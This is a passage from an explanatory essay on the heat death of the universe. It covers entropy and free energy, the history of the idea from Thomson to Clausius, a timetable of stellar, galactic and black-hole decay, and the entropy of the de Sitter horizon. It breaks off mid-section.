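# The heat death of the universe and the limits it sets on computation

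## What heat death means

The heat death of the universe is a state in which entropy has reached its maximum, so nothing can extract work. An engine needs a physical difference to run, such as the temperature difference between a hot boiler and a cold condenser. A computer also needs a physical difference whenever it erases information, because resetting a bit of unknown value to a standard value increases entropy elsewhere. Using these differences reduces them, and in the standard cosmological model the total within any observer's reach is finite, because the entropy of that region cannot exceed about 3 × 10¹²² in units of Boltzmann's constant.

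### A hot body, a cold body and an engine

If a litre of water at 90 °C is put in contact with a litre at 10 °C inside an insulated box, heat flows from the hot water to the cold until both reach 50 °C. No energy has left the box, but the two litres can no longer drive a heat engine, as they could have while their temperatures differed. Physicists say that the two bodies have *thermalised*, meaning that they now share one temperature. *Equilibrium* is the wider condition in which temperature, pressure, chemical composition and everything else no longer tend to change.

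*Entropy* measures the loss. It is proportional to the logarithm of W, the number of microscopic states (the positions and speeds of all the molecules) compatible with what an observer knows of the system: S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Dividing S by k ln 2 gives the entropy in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the exact state. Two lukewarm litres have far more compatible states than one hot litre and one cold one, which is why heat flows from hot to cold and not back. For two bodies of equal heat capacity C, starting at absolute temperatures T₁ and T₂, direct contact raises the entropy by C ln[(T₁ + T₂)²/(4T₁T₂)]. For the water, the increase is about 65 joules per kelvin, or nearly 7 × 10²⁴ bits.

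A perfect engine, which produces no entropy, could run between the two litres instead. It takes heat from the hot water, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to the cold water. Since the total entropy stays fixed, the temperatures meet at √(T₁T₂), which is 47.5 °C rather than 50 °C. The hot litre gives up about 178 kilojoules, the cold litre receives 157, and the remaining 21 become work. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, asked more generally in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852) how much work perfect engines could get out of an unevenly heated solid if no heat leaked by conduction.

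*Negentropy* is the difference between the greatest entropy a system could have at its given energy and the entropy it actually has. For the two separate litres it is 65 joules per kelvin, exactly the entropy that direct contact would produce. *Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can become work, given its surroundings. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies both ideas to the universe and gives the magnitude of its free energy as temperature times negentropy, provided that total energy is conserved. The same rule holds closely for the water, where 65 joules per kelvin times 323 kelvin gives 21 kilojoules. The condition matters in cosmology because radiation loses energy as space expands, so negentropy is the safer quantity to track.

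Life on Earth depends on an increase in entropy rather than a net gain of energy. The Earth sends back into space roughly as much energy as it receives from the Sun. From the temperatures of the Sun's surface (about 5,000 K) and the Earth's (about 300 K), Frautschi (1982) estimates in *Entropy in an Expanding Universe* that about 17 photons leave for each one that arrives. The entropy of free particles is very roughly Boltzmann's constant times their number, so the outgoing radiation carries much more entropy than the incoming sunlight.

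### Reservoirs and baths

If the cold litre is replaced with a lake at 10 °C, the hot litre can cool all the way to 10 °C, because the lake does not noticeably warm. A perfect engine then gets about 40 kilojoules of work out of the hot water, nearly twice as much as before. The hot water starts in the same state in both cases, but it has more free energy with the lake because its surroundings are different.

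The lake stands in for a *bath*, an effectively infinite system at a temperature nobody controls. The cold litre is a *reservoir*, a bounded system that its owners can control and with which they can exchange heat, work or entropy. Textbooks often call a bath a "heat reservoir", which hides the distinction. A bath absorbs any amount of heat without warming, so its temperature alone determines how much energy it takes to get rid of a given amount of entropy. A reservoir has less room for entropy the more it takes in, whatever its temperature, and once full it is useless until someone moves the entropy elsewhere. A bath can also change on its own while its users wait, as the radiation that fills space does by cooling. Whether waiting gains anything then depends on whether the bath or the reservoir is the real constraint.

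Heat death can occur at any temperature, because the definition requires only that no usable difference remain. The box of water is dead at 50 °C, and a furnace sealed off in perfect equilibrium at 5,000 °C would be too. A perfect engine that draws heat at temperature T₁ and rejects it at T₂ converts the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ into work, so a source at 2 K beside a sink at 1 K yields as much work per unit of heat as a source at 600 K beside a sink at 300 K. People tend to picture heat death as a freeze because an expanding universe does grow cold.

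### Where the idea came from

Thomson's 1852 paper starts from steam engines. He argued that when heat passes from a warm body to a cooler one by any route other than a perfect engine, mechanical energy is wasted. Since this energy cannot be destroyed, it must be transformed in a way that nobody can fully reverse. Friction, conduction and most absorption of light have this effect. Even with the best engines of the day, he estimated, at least three quarters of the work spent in friction could not be recovered. He concluded that the Earth must become unfit for human beings within a finite time, unless something happens that the known laws forbid.

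Two years later, Hermann von Helmholtz extended the argument to the whole universe in his lecture *On the Interaction of Natural Forces*. He divided the universe's "force" (now called energy) into heat that must remain heat and energy that can still change form. Each natural process turns some of the second kind into the first. Left to itself, the universe would therefore end in "eternal rest", with all its energy as heat at a single temperature. Helmholtz credited this inference to Thomson and said it holds only if Carnot's law proves universally correct. Under that law, heat can do work only when it passes from a warmer to a colder body.

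The German physicist Rudolf Clausius supplied the missing quantity, which he named "entropy" in *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie* (1865). He took the word from the Greek for transformation and chose a form that would resemble "energy". He closed the paper with two laws for the universe: its energy is constant, and its entropy tends toward a maximum. He also admitted that he had not yet worked out how to treat radiant heat. This gap was bigger than he could have known, since the background radiation now contains about a billion photons for every proton or neutron. *A Sense of Crisis* (Kragh, 2012) recounts that in 1867 Clausius described the end as an equilibrium of unchanging death and stressed that the entropy law contradicted the popular belief in a universe whose conditions recur for ever.

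In 1862 Thomson wrote that a finite universe would end in universal rest and death. But he could not conceive of a limit to the extent of matter, so he did not conclude that the universe would end this way.

If entropy always increases, a universe that had existed forever should already have reached maximum entropy, and the Sun should not be shining. In *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe*, Kragh (2017) reports that from about 1870 writers concluded from this that the world had a beginning, and many of them also inferred a creator. The reasoning is older than thermodynamics. Kragh quotes the astronomer James Ferguson, who argued in 1757 that a world left to Newton's forces from eternity would have ended long ago. Opponents replied that the second law might not apply to an infinitely large universe, or that undiscovered processes might lower entropy again. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel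 rejected the law. Most physicists and astronomers stayed out of the debate.

The argument for a beginning needs more than the second law. Entropy must also have a finite maximum and rise fast enough to reach it. Thomson's infinite universe gave a fair reason to doubt that there is a finite maximum. Modern cosmology resolves the puzzle by accepting that there was a beginning, at least for the universe as we know it. The hot, dense early state existed about 13.8 billion years ago, too recently for everything to have run down. The difficulty is now to explain that early state. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) argues that because entropy cannot decrease and is not at its maximum now, the universe must have started in a very special state of low entropy.

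### Three conditions that share the name

In the strict sense, which Clausius had in mind, heat death means that entropy has reached its maximum. Ćirković treats this as the classical definition in *Entropy and Eschatology* and points out problems with it. Entropy can rise forever without reaching its maximum if the maximum keeps increasing. The definition must also specify a region, because the total entropy of the universe may not be finite, as John Barrow notes in *Entropic Principles* (1999).

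Frautschi worked out a case in which the maximum possible entropy grows faster than the actual entropy. He considered a "causal region", meaning the volume whose parts can affect one another in the time the universe takes to double in scale. Such a region would have the most entropy if all its energy E were in a single black hole, whose entropy is proportional to E². In a universe of critical density, the borderline between eternal expansion and recollapse, E grows in proportion to the time t, so the maximum entropy grows as t². The entropy of the gas in the region grows only as t to the power 3/2 while radiation dominates, and as t once matter does. The ratio of actual to maximum entropy therefore keeps falling. The formation of stars and black holes raises the ratio for a while, but the actual entropy still does not reach the maximum.

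Frautschi concluded that such a universe does "die", even though it never reaches equilibrium. In a comoving volume, one that expands with space so that the same matter stays inside it, entropy levels off at a constant far below the maximum possible, because matter thins out until the processes that would produce more entropy are slower than the expansion. Entropy could still rise in principle, but nothing in the volume raises it. This conclusion assumes that superclusters of galaxies are the largest structures gravity can bind. If gravity bound ever larger structures, black holes might keep merging forever and entropy might rise without limit, in which case the universe would not die even in this sense. His models also leave out the cosmological constant, which changes the answer again.

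Gravity could also still yield work from matter that has thermalised internally. A stone on a shelf can drive a machine as it falls, even if it is at the same temperature as the floor, and Thomson listed weights at a height among his stores of mechanical energy. Gravity can also yield work on much larger scales. Standard statistical mechanics assumes that particles influence one another only at short range, and gravity breaks that assumption. A big enough box of gas at a uniform temperature eventually clumps into stars, which creates temperature differences. This clumping has no natural stopping point. When N black holes of equal mass merge into one that keeps all their mass, the total entropy rises N-fold, so further clumping is always more probable. Ćirković mentions a related oddity, which is that a star given more energy becomes larger and cooler once it settles.

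In Frautschi's analysis, the hot gas of the early universe was nearly uniform and had as much thermal and chemical entropy as it could hold, but very little gravitational entropy. Its temperature alone would have suggested that the universe had already reached heat death when it was one second old.

### The cosmology that decides between them

The kind of heat death ahead depends on how space expands. Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor a(t), which doubles when the distances between unbound galaxies double. Light waves stretch by the same factor, so the *cosmic background radiation*, left over from the hot early universe, cools as 1/a. Its temperature is 2.725 K today and will be half that when a has doubled. Because this radiation fills all of space at a temperature nobody controls, it is the obvious heat bath for any engine of the far future.

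As the universe expands, the density of matter falls as 1/a³ and that of radiation as 1/a⁴, where a is the scale factor. The *cosmological constant*, the simplest form of dark energy, is an energy density of empty space that stays constant and makes the expansion accelerate. It already makes up about 70 per cent of the total energy density, and its share can only grow. In the long run, a becomes proportional to e^(Ht) for a constant rate H, and the universe approaches *de Sitter space*, which is empty and expands exponentially for ever.

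Exponential expansion creates an *event horizon*, a boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach a given observer. Its distance is how far light can still travel in the whole of the future, allowing for the stretching of space, and is given by c∫dt/a(t) from now to infinity. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* notes that this integral may not converge, in which case there is no event horizon. In a universe of critical density containing only matter, a grows as t to the power 2/3 and the integral increases without limit, so light from any galaxy eventually arrives. With exponential growth, and a set to 1 today, the integral converges to c/H, and light that sets out today from farther away never reaches us.

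Barrow found that in universes that expand for ever, the gap between the actual entropy and the maximum possible entropy normally keeps widening, so that not even a gravitational heat death need occur "unless there is a positive cosmological constant". Such a constant produces an event horizon, which stops that maximum from growing indefinitely. Ćirković argues that heat death then has a workable definition again, as the state of maximal entropy within the horizon, and is inescapable.

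## How stars, black holes and matter run down

Long before entropy inside the horizon reaches its maximum, matter gradually loses the differences that can be used to do work. *A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1997) provides the usual timetable, covering stars, galaxies and black holes over roughly the next 10¹⁰⁰ years. It was completed shortly before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and it treats a cosmological constant as one possibility among several. Including the constant greatly changes what happens between galaxies but has very little effect inside them. The timetable below includes this correction and assumes that dark energy stays constant.

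| Years from now | What happens | What disappears | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5 × 10¹¹ | Bound groups of galaxies become isolated | Access to outside matter | Follows from a cosmological constant |
| 1.2 × 10¹² | Background radiation cools to the horizon temperature | Any gain from a still colder bath | Cooling established; horizon temperature never measured |
| 10¹²–10¹⁴ | Star formation and ordinary fusion end | Fuel that stars can burn | Established physics |
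| 10¹⁹–10²⁰ | Galaxies eject most of their stars | Gravitational energy of orbits | Established physics, rough timing |
| Over 10³⁴, or never | Protons decay | Mass-energy of ordinary matter | Untested |
| 2 × 10⁷⁰ | A black hole of 10 solar masses evaporates | Mass-energy of the hole | Widely accepted theory, never observed |
| 10⁹⁶–10⁹⁷ | The largest galactic black holes evaporate | Mass-energy of the hole | Widely accepted theory, never observed |

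### Stars run out of fuel

A helium nucleus has about 0.7 per cent less mass than the four hydrogen nuclei that form it, and a star radiates the difference as energy. Small stars burn much more slowly than large ones. A star of M solar masses lasts about 10¹⁰ years divided by M to the power 3 or 4, so the Sun lasts about 10 billion years and a star with a tenth of its mass about 10 trillion. Stars below a quarter of the Sun's mass also mix their contents thoroughly, so they burn nearly all their hydrogen instead of only what is in the core. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80 per cent of all the stars that have ever formed have hardly begun to age.

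A typical spiral galaxy would run out of gas for new stars in 5 to 15 billion years at its current rate of star formation, but that rate falls as the gas thins out. If it falls in proportion to the remaining gas, the supply lasts 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars also return some gas, and a little more falls in from outside, so Adams and Laughlin estimate that normal star formation will end in 10¹² to 10¹⁴ years. The longest-lived stars burn out at about the same time.

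That leaves cold remnants. White dwarfs, the dense cores that ordinary stars leave behind, make up 55 per cent of them by number and 88 per cent by mass. Nearly all the others are brown dwarfs, balls of gas too light to have ignited. Neutron stars make up about a quarter of one per cent by number.

The brown dwarfs in this population still contain nuclear fuel, because they never burned their hydrogen. Adams and Laughlin calculate that two of them collide somewhere in the galaxy about once every 10¹¹ years, and that a typical collision makes a star just heavy enough to shine. Since such a star lasts about 2.5 × 10¹³ years, a galaxy that now has 10¹¹ stars would still have around a hundred shining at any time.

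### Bound groups become isolated

Meanwhile, the space between groups of galaxies expands exponentially. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* uses a cosmological constant that puts the event horizon about 18 billion light-years away and makes distances between unbound objects grow by a factor of e (2.718) every 18 billion years. An object now at distance d therefore reaches the horizon distance R after 18 ln(R/d) billion years. Objects held together by gravity do not move apart in this way.

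Krauss and Starkman assume that gravity holds together the local supercluster, with a radius of 10 megaparsecs, or about 30 million light-years. They get a ratio R/d of 5,000 and a time of 150 billion years. But their conversion of megaparsecs into metres is too small by a factor of ten. The ratio should be about 600, and the time about 115 billion years. The supercluster is also too loosely bound to stay together as the expansion of the universe accelerates. The largest bound structure around us is the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small companions. For a galaxy just beyond it, 10 million light-years away, the time is about 135 billion years. These times are similar because they depend on the logarithm of the ratio.

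A receding galaxy fades gradually. Its light becomes fainter and more stretched until, after a little more than two trillion years, even its gamma rays have wavelengths longer than the horizon's diameter. By then, anyone in the Local Group can use only the group's own matter. Adams and Laughlin expect the Local Group's galaxies to have merged into one within 10¹¹ to 10¹² years.

The same expansion cools the cosmic background radiation. Its temperature halves about every 12 billion years and reaches a hundredth of a kelvin after about 100 billion. In theory, the event horizon has a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and the surroundings cannot cool below that. For the background to reach this limit from today's 2.725 K, the scale factor must grow by a factor of 2.725/(2 × 10⁻³⁰), or about 1.4 × 10³⁰. This is about e⁶⁹, so at 18 billion years per factor of e, the cooling takes about 1.2 × 10¹²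 years. If the universe contained only matter, it would take about 2 × 10⁵⁵ years.

Adams and Laughlin found that in an open universe with no cosmological constant, radiation from stars, annihilating dark matter, decaying protons and evaporating black holes would each dominate the background in turn. Under exponential expansion, this radiation cannot build up, because it stretches until it is colder than the horizon within about two trillion years of leaving its source.

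### Galaxies come apart

Stars in a galaxy almost never collide, but they slightly change each other's speeds as they pass. Some eventually gain enough speed to escape, and those left behind settle closer together, releasing the gravitational energy that the escaping stars carry away. For N stars moving at speed v in a galaxy of size r, these small changes add up over a relaxation time of (r/v) × N/[12 ln(N/2)]. Escape takes about a hundred relaxation times, or about 10¹⁹ years for a galaxy with 10¹¹ stars, a size of 10 kiloparsecs and random speeds of 40 kilometres per second.

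Gravitational waves drain energy from stars' orbits, so the stars spiral inwards. But this takes about 10²⁴ years, and by then most stars will have left the galaxy. Adams and Laughlin estimate very roughly that 1 to 10 per cent of the stars end up in the central black hole, which grows to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ solar masses. Stars lose their planets much earlier. At the present density of stars, another star passes inside an orbit the size of the Earth's about every 10¹⁵ years, and it would probably eject the planet.

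All of this follows from well-tested gravitational physics. The date is less certain because a dark matter halo slows the escape and pairs of orbiting stars complicate it.

The accelerating expansion of the universe makes each escape permanent. An ejected star drifts away from its old galaxy until the expansion carries it towards the horizon, as it does other galaxies. The star is alone within a time that is negligible compared with 10¹⁹ years. Adams and Laughlin also considered the same process on the scale of superclusters, with giant black holes picking up stray stars over some 10³³ years. A cosmological constant rules this out because superclusters disperse long before then.

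If dark matter consists of heavy particles that annihilate when they meet, white dwarfs in this period would capture them, and the heat from annihilation would keep the stars at about 63 K until the supply in the galaxy's halo ran out after some 10²⁵ years. No experiment has confirmed that such particles exist, and a star ejected from the galaxy would leave most of the supply behind.

### Ordinary matter may decay

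A white dwarf that has cooled completely still has nearly all its mass-energy. Ordinary physics offers no way to release it, because no observed reaction changes the total number of protons and neutrons (strictly, of the quarks inside them). Grand unified theories, which treat the forces of particle physics as aspects of a single force, allow a proton to decay into lighter particles such as a positron and a pion.

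Experiments set only a lower limit on the proton's lifetime, and nobody has a firm upper limit. Adams and Laughlin used the lower limit at the time, 10³² years. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since raised it above 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. In the simplest theories, the lifetime depends on the fourth power of the mass of an undiscovered particle, so a tenfold error in that mass changes the lifetime by a factor of 10,000. Less direct decays could take up to about 10²⁰⁰ years. Quantum gravity might also destroy protons through short-lived microscopic black holes, and Adams and Laughlin quote estimates of 10⁴⁶ to 10¹⁶⁹ years for this process.

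The main scenario assumes a proton lifetime of 10³⁷ years. Each decay produces a positron, which annihilates with an electron, and a pion, which turns into light. The star absorbs most of the energy. A white dwarf would then shine with about 400 watts at a surface temperature of 0.06 K. As it lost mass, it would turn mostly into hydrogen and swell. After about 20 proton lifetimes, it would be a ball of 10²⁴ grams, transparent to its own heat radiation. *The Gravitational Demise of Cold Degenerate Stars* describes the same decline for protons that decay through microscopic black holes, with an assumed lifetime of 10⁴⁵ years. At that rate, the white dwarf would shine with about 4 millionths of a watt.

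Under a more recent proposal, dead stars would evaporate even if grand unified theories are wrong. Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke (2023), in *Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation*, argued that curved space can by itself separate the pairs of particles that quantum theory allows to appear briefly in a vacuum. Some of these particles would escape, and the object curving the space would lose mass. Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, applied the idea to dead stars and found that an object's lifetime varies as its density to the power −3/2. This gives about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years for a neutron star, 3 × 10⁷⁸ for a heavy white dwarf and 3 × 10⁸⁹ for the Moon. They acknowledge that one escaping pair carries far less energy than a proton's mass, so it is unclear how an individual proton would disappear.

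Other physicists reject the mechanism. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla objected in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"* (2023) that its main formula is incomplete. The known rate at which an electric field creates particles comes from an infinite sum, they argued, and the formula keeps only the lowest order. The original three answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023) that they had not made this kind of approximation and that their formula holds to second order in the curvature.

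A more damaging objection is that a field that never changes supplies no energy to create particles. To create a pair of massless particles, a field must supply at least as much energy as the speed of light times the pair's momentum. Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli (2024), in *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions*, show that the full formula contains a step function that enforces this threshold. The 2023 derivation neglected how the field varies in space and time, so the step function had to be evaluated at zero, where it has no definite value. The derivation used one half. Boasso and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would predict particle creation even if only a field with a constant mass were present. They add that explicit calculations around ordinary stars show no outward flow of energy.

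Their argument covers weak, unchanging gravitational fields like that of an undisturbed white dwarf, so it applies directly to the 10⁷⁸-year figure. It allows for an exception where there is an event horizon and does not contradict the standard account of black holes. A pulsating star can also create particles. *Spontaneous particle creation by oscillating compact stars* (del Río and López-Oliver, 2026) confirmed this with a calculation that modelled the star as a reflecting sphere that oscillates for a while and then stops. But a dead star does not pulsate for 10⁷⁸ years. Unless someone answers the threshold objection, the 10⁷⁸-year lifetime deserves much less confidence than the evaporation times of black holes.

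Falcke and colleagues cite an estimate that white dwarfs could last up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years if protons are stable and unchanging stars do not evaporate. They would then outlast every black hole. Fusion would eventually change them, because nuclei in their cold, dense interiors very occasionally tunnel through their mutual repulsion.

### Black holes evaporate

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that a black hole radiates like a warm body. Its temperature is T = ħc³/(8πGMk), where M is its mass, G is Newton's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A hole's surface area grows as M², and each unit of area radiates in proportion to T⁴, so the total power varies as 1/M². A hole therefore shrinks faster as it gets lighter. Adding up the whole process gives a lifetime of

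t = 5120πG²M³/(ħc⁴),

or 2.1 × 10⁶⁷ years for one solar mass. This counts only light and treats the hole as a perfect radiator. A full calculation changes the result by a factor of about two.

A stellar black hole of 10 solar masses has a temperature of 6 × 10⁻⁹ K and lasts about 2 × 10⁷⁰ years. The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, with about 6 × 10⁹ solar masses, has a temperature of 10⁻¹⁷ K and lasts about 4.5 × 10⁹⁶ years. Falcke and colleagues calculate a lifetime of 2 × 10⁹⁶ years for it, because they include a disputed mechanism that emits particles in addition to Hawking radiation.

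Adams and Laughlin give a lifetime of 10⁸³ years for a black hole of a million solar masses, about 1/200 of what this formula gives. Their equation produces that figure if the black hole can emit about a hundred kinds of particle. That assumption is reasonable for a tiny, very hot black hole, but one of a million solar masses is too cold, at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ K, to emit much except light and gravitational waves.

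Each of these holes now absorbs more energy from the background radiation than it emits. A hole starts to shrink only once the background is colder than the hole, which will take about 360 billion years for the 10-solar-mass hole and about 720 billion for the one in M87. Both delays are negligible compared with the holes' lifetimes.

Nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a real black hole, and the radiation from any hole that a star could form would be far too faint to detect. Most physicists accept it because several independent derivations agree and because it fits the thermodynamics of black holes. The case for it is weaker than the case for stellar fusion but much stronger than the case for proton decay.

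### What is left inside one horizon

Matter that gravity does not hold together thins out quickly. Today's observable universe contains about 10⁷⁸ protons and neutrons. If they were spread evenly, there would be less than one particle within a horizon's distance after about 1.1 × 10¹² years. Once the galaxies have dispersed, the region within a typical horizon therefore contains a single dead star, one large black hole with perhaps a few companions, or nothing.

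After the star or black hole has gone, its radiation travels towards the horizon and fades within another two trillion years. In a flat universe without a cosmological constant, Adams and Laughlin expected leftover electrons and positrons to pair up into enormous atoms after about 10⁸⁵ years. These atoms would slowly shrink and annihilate until about 10¹⁴¹ years. But they would start out larger than today's horizon, so accelerating expansion would pull the particles apart before they could pair. Nearly empty de Sitter space then remains at the horizon temperature.

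Matter left to itself wastes most of its negentropy. Starlight leaves a star's surface at several thousand kelvin and spreads into surroundings at 2.7 K. A perfect engine operating between 5,000 K and 2.7 K could turn more than 99.9 per cent of the heat it absorbs into work, but without an engine none of the heat becomes work. Fusion also releases less than 1 per cent of a star's mass-energy. If the rest emerges later, through decay or evaporation, it escapes as faint radiation.

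The ejection of stars wastes even more. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so a central hole that captures 1 to 10 per cent of a galaxy's stars gains only 0.01 to 1 per cent of the entropy that all of them could have had in a single hole. Even this small gain occurs without driving an engine or erasing any bits. The rest of the possible gain is lost when the ejected stars cross the cosmological horizon.

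## The maximum entropy of an accelerating universe

When a star crosses the cosmic event horizon, the region inside loses the star's entropy. Physicists preserve the second law by assigning an entropy to the horizon itself, and this entropy is far larger than that of everything inside. It is greatest, at about 3.3 × 10¹²² k, when the region is empty. Both the formula for the horizon's entropy and the reasoning behind it come from the study of black holes.

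### Why black holes remove the usual limit

Jacob Bekenstein argued in the early 1970s that black holes must have entropy, because otherwise anyone could reduce the entropy of the world by dropping hot gas into one. He made the entropy proportional to the area of the hole's surface, and Hawking's temperature formula then fixed the constant. A body at temperature T gains entropy dE/T when it absorbs a small amount of energy dE. For a black hole of mass M, the energy is Mc² and the temperature is proportional to 1/M, so each extra kilogram adds more entropy than the one before. Adding up these contributions from zero mass gives

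S = 4πGkM²/(ħc) = kA/(4ℓ²),

where A is the area of the hole's surface and ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2010) uses 11 to 21 k per proton or neutron for stars like the Sun, or about 2 × 10⁵⁸ k for the Sun itself. Turning the Sun into a black hole would multiply its entropy by about 5 × 10¹⁸. Because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, a few large black holes can have more entropy than many small ones. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, with about four million solar masses, has an entropy of nearly 2 × 10⁹⁰ k, which is more than that of all the cosmic background radiation in the observable universe.

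Black holes have so much entropy because they are so cold. According to *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026), black holes absorbed slightly less energy than stars radiated about ten billion years ago, when galaxies were forming stars fastest. But much of the starlight ended up as heat radiation from dust at about 35 K, while a black hole of 10⁸ solar masses has a temperature of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ K. A joule therefore produces about 6 × 10¹⁶ times as much entropy in the black hole as in the dust.

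Merging black holes always raises their total entropy, so there is no maximum as long as more mass is available. Even with a fixed amount of energy, entropy can rise beyond that of a single black hole, because in a large enough space the hole evaporates into radiation that carries more entropy than the hole had. Any overall maximum must therefore come from a limit on the space and energy within reach, which a cosmological constant provides.

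### The temperature and entropy of the horizon

In 1977, Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking extended the thermodynamics of black holes to de Sitter space. An observer there can exchange signals only with a limited region, which physicists call the observer's *static patch*. Its boundary is the event horizon, at the distance r = c/H. Gibbons and Hawking gave the horizon a temperature and an entropy:

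T = ħH/(2πk) = ħc/(2πkr) and S = kA/(4ℓ²) = πkr²/ℓ².

The entropy formula is the same as for a black hole. The temperature is what a thermometer at rest in otherwise empty de Sitter space would eventually show.

Papers quote either 2.2 or 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K for the horizon temperature because they use different expansion rates. The present rate, 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec, gives 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, but matter still contributes to that rate. When only the cosmological constant remains, the rate will fall to √0.685 of its present value, or about 56 kilometres per second per megaparsec. This gives 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the right temperature for the end state. The horizon will then be about 17.5 billion light-years away.

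Today's event horizon is slightly closer than its final distance. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, put it at 16.7 billion light-years, with an entropy of 2.99 × 10¹²² k. Izaurieta and colleagues obtain 2.95 × 10¹²² k and find that it is growing by 5.3 × 10¹¹¹ k a year. They give the final value as about 3.1 × 10¹²² k, but the formula gives 3.3 × 10¹²² k with their own cosmological parameters. The horizon has therefore reached about 90 per cent of its final entropy. Profumo and colleagues point out that if dark energy decays, there may be no event horizon and no such limit.

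The cosmological horizon differs from a black hole's surface in two ways. Everyone who stays outside a black hole agrees on where its surface is, but observers in distant galaxies each have their own cosmological horizon. Also, a black hole grows when matter falls in, while the cosmological horizon shrinks when there is matter inside it and grows again when the matter leaves.

### Why empty space has the most entropy

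It might seem easy to beat empty space by adding something with entropy of its own. A black hole is the obvious candidate, since nothing else of the same mass and size has more entropy. Suppose that a black hole of 10¹² solar masses sits at the centre of an otherwise empty static patch. General relativity places the horizons at the distances R where

1 − 2GM/(c²R) − R²/r² = 0.

Without the hole, the only solution is R = r, the ordinary horizon. Adding the hole introduces a second solution close to 2GM/c², the surface of the hole, and moves the outer solution inwards to about r − GM/c². A hole of 10¹² solar masses moves the horizon, which is 17.5 billion light-years away, inwards by about 0.16 light-years.

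The horizon has so much entropy that even a tiny change in its radius has a large effect. When the radius shrinks by a fraction of 9 × 10⁻¹², the area shrinks by twice that fraction, and the horizon loses about 6 × 10¹¹¹ k of entropy. *An Algebra of Observables for de Sitter Space* (Chandrasekaran, Longo and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule that an object of energy E lowers the horizon entropy by E/T, where T is the horizon temperature. Dividing the black hole's mass-energy by 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K gives the same result.

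The hole contributes only about 10¹⁰¹ k, while adding it reduces the entropy of the cosmological horizon by about 56 billion times that amount. For any small hole, the ratio of entropy gained to entropy lost equals the hole's radius divided by the horizon's radius. The gain would equal the loss only if the hole were about as large as the horizon, and the approximation fails at that size.

The exact solution shows that even the largest hole falls short. If b is the radius of the hole and c′ the radius of the cosmological horizon around it, the two satisfy b² + c′² + bc′ = r². Entropy is proportional to the square of the radius, so the combined entropy of the two horizons, as a fraction of the entropy of empty space, is

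(b² + c′²)/r² = 1 − bc′/r².

A black hole's horizon and the cosmological horizon together have less entropy than empty de Sitter space, whatever the size of the hole. The hole cannot grow indefinitely, because the two horizons meet when its mass reaches about 2 × 10²² solar masses, roughly the mass of all the matter now inside the cosmological horizon. *Notes on de Sitter space* (Mühlmann, 2026) shows that each horizon then has one third of the entropy of empty space, for a total of two thirds.

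Ordinary matter and radiation offset far less of the horizon's lost entropy than black holes do. Each joule inside the patch lowers the horizon's entropy by 1/T, or about 4.5 × 10²⁹ joules per kelvin, where T is the horizon's temperature. A joule of background radiation at 2.7 K has an entropy of only about half a joule per kelvin. Radiation could offset the loss only if it were about as cold as the horizon, but its typical wavelength would then exceed the horizon's radius, so the patch could hold hardly any of it.

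*A Background Independent Algebra in Quantum Gravity* (2023) recounts an older argument for the same conclusion that doesn't require examining particular objects. Expansion eventually carries away whatever a static patch contains at first, leaving the patch empty. If entropy never decreases, no earlier state can have had more entropy than the empty one.

This depends on the *generalised second law*, under which the sum of horizon entropy and ordinary entropy never falls. Profumo and colleagues cite a proof of the law for small disturbances of empty de Sitter space. The real universe's history involves larger disturbances, but Egan and Lineweaver cite calculations for a range of cosmological models in which the horizon's growing entropy makes up for the entropy of the matter that leaves. The argument also assumes that the patch empties, whereas a universe with enough matter would collapse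 before the cosmological constant took over.

In *Positive Vacuum Energy and the N-bound* (2000), Raphael Bousso argued that the entropy any observer can access is at most 3π/Λ, the entropy of empty de Sitter space, where Λ is the cosmological constant in Planck units. He meant the bound to hold for any universe with a positive cosmological constant, even one that collapses. A related bound limits the entropy of an object inside the horizon to the amount by which the object reduces the horizon's entropy. If the object had more entropy than that, total entropy would fall when it crossed the horizon.

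Bousso, Oliver DeWolfe and Robert Myers showed in *Unbounded Entropy in Spacetimes with Positive Cosmological Constant* (2002) that entropy can exceed Bousso's general bound in some stable solutions with more than four dimensions of space and time. Those solutions contain strong fields wrapped around extra dimensions. They do not describe a four-dimensional universe already approaching de Sitter space, for which the second-law argument and the black hole calculation give the same result.

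### Today's entropy, counted in two ways

The universe's entropy is far below this maximum, but how far depends on what one counts. Egan and Lineweaver use two methods. One adds up the entropy of everything in a comoving volume, leaving out the cosmological horizon. Matter is spread evenly on large scales, so as much entropy flows into the volume as out of it. They use the volume that the observable universe occupies today, which has a radius of 46.9 billion light-years.

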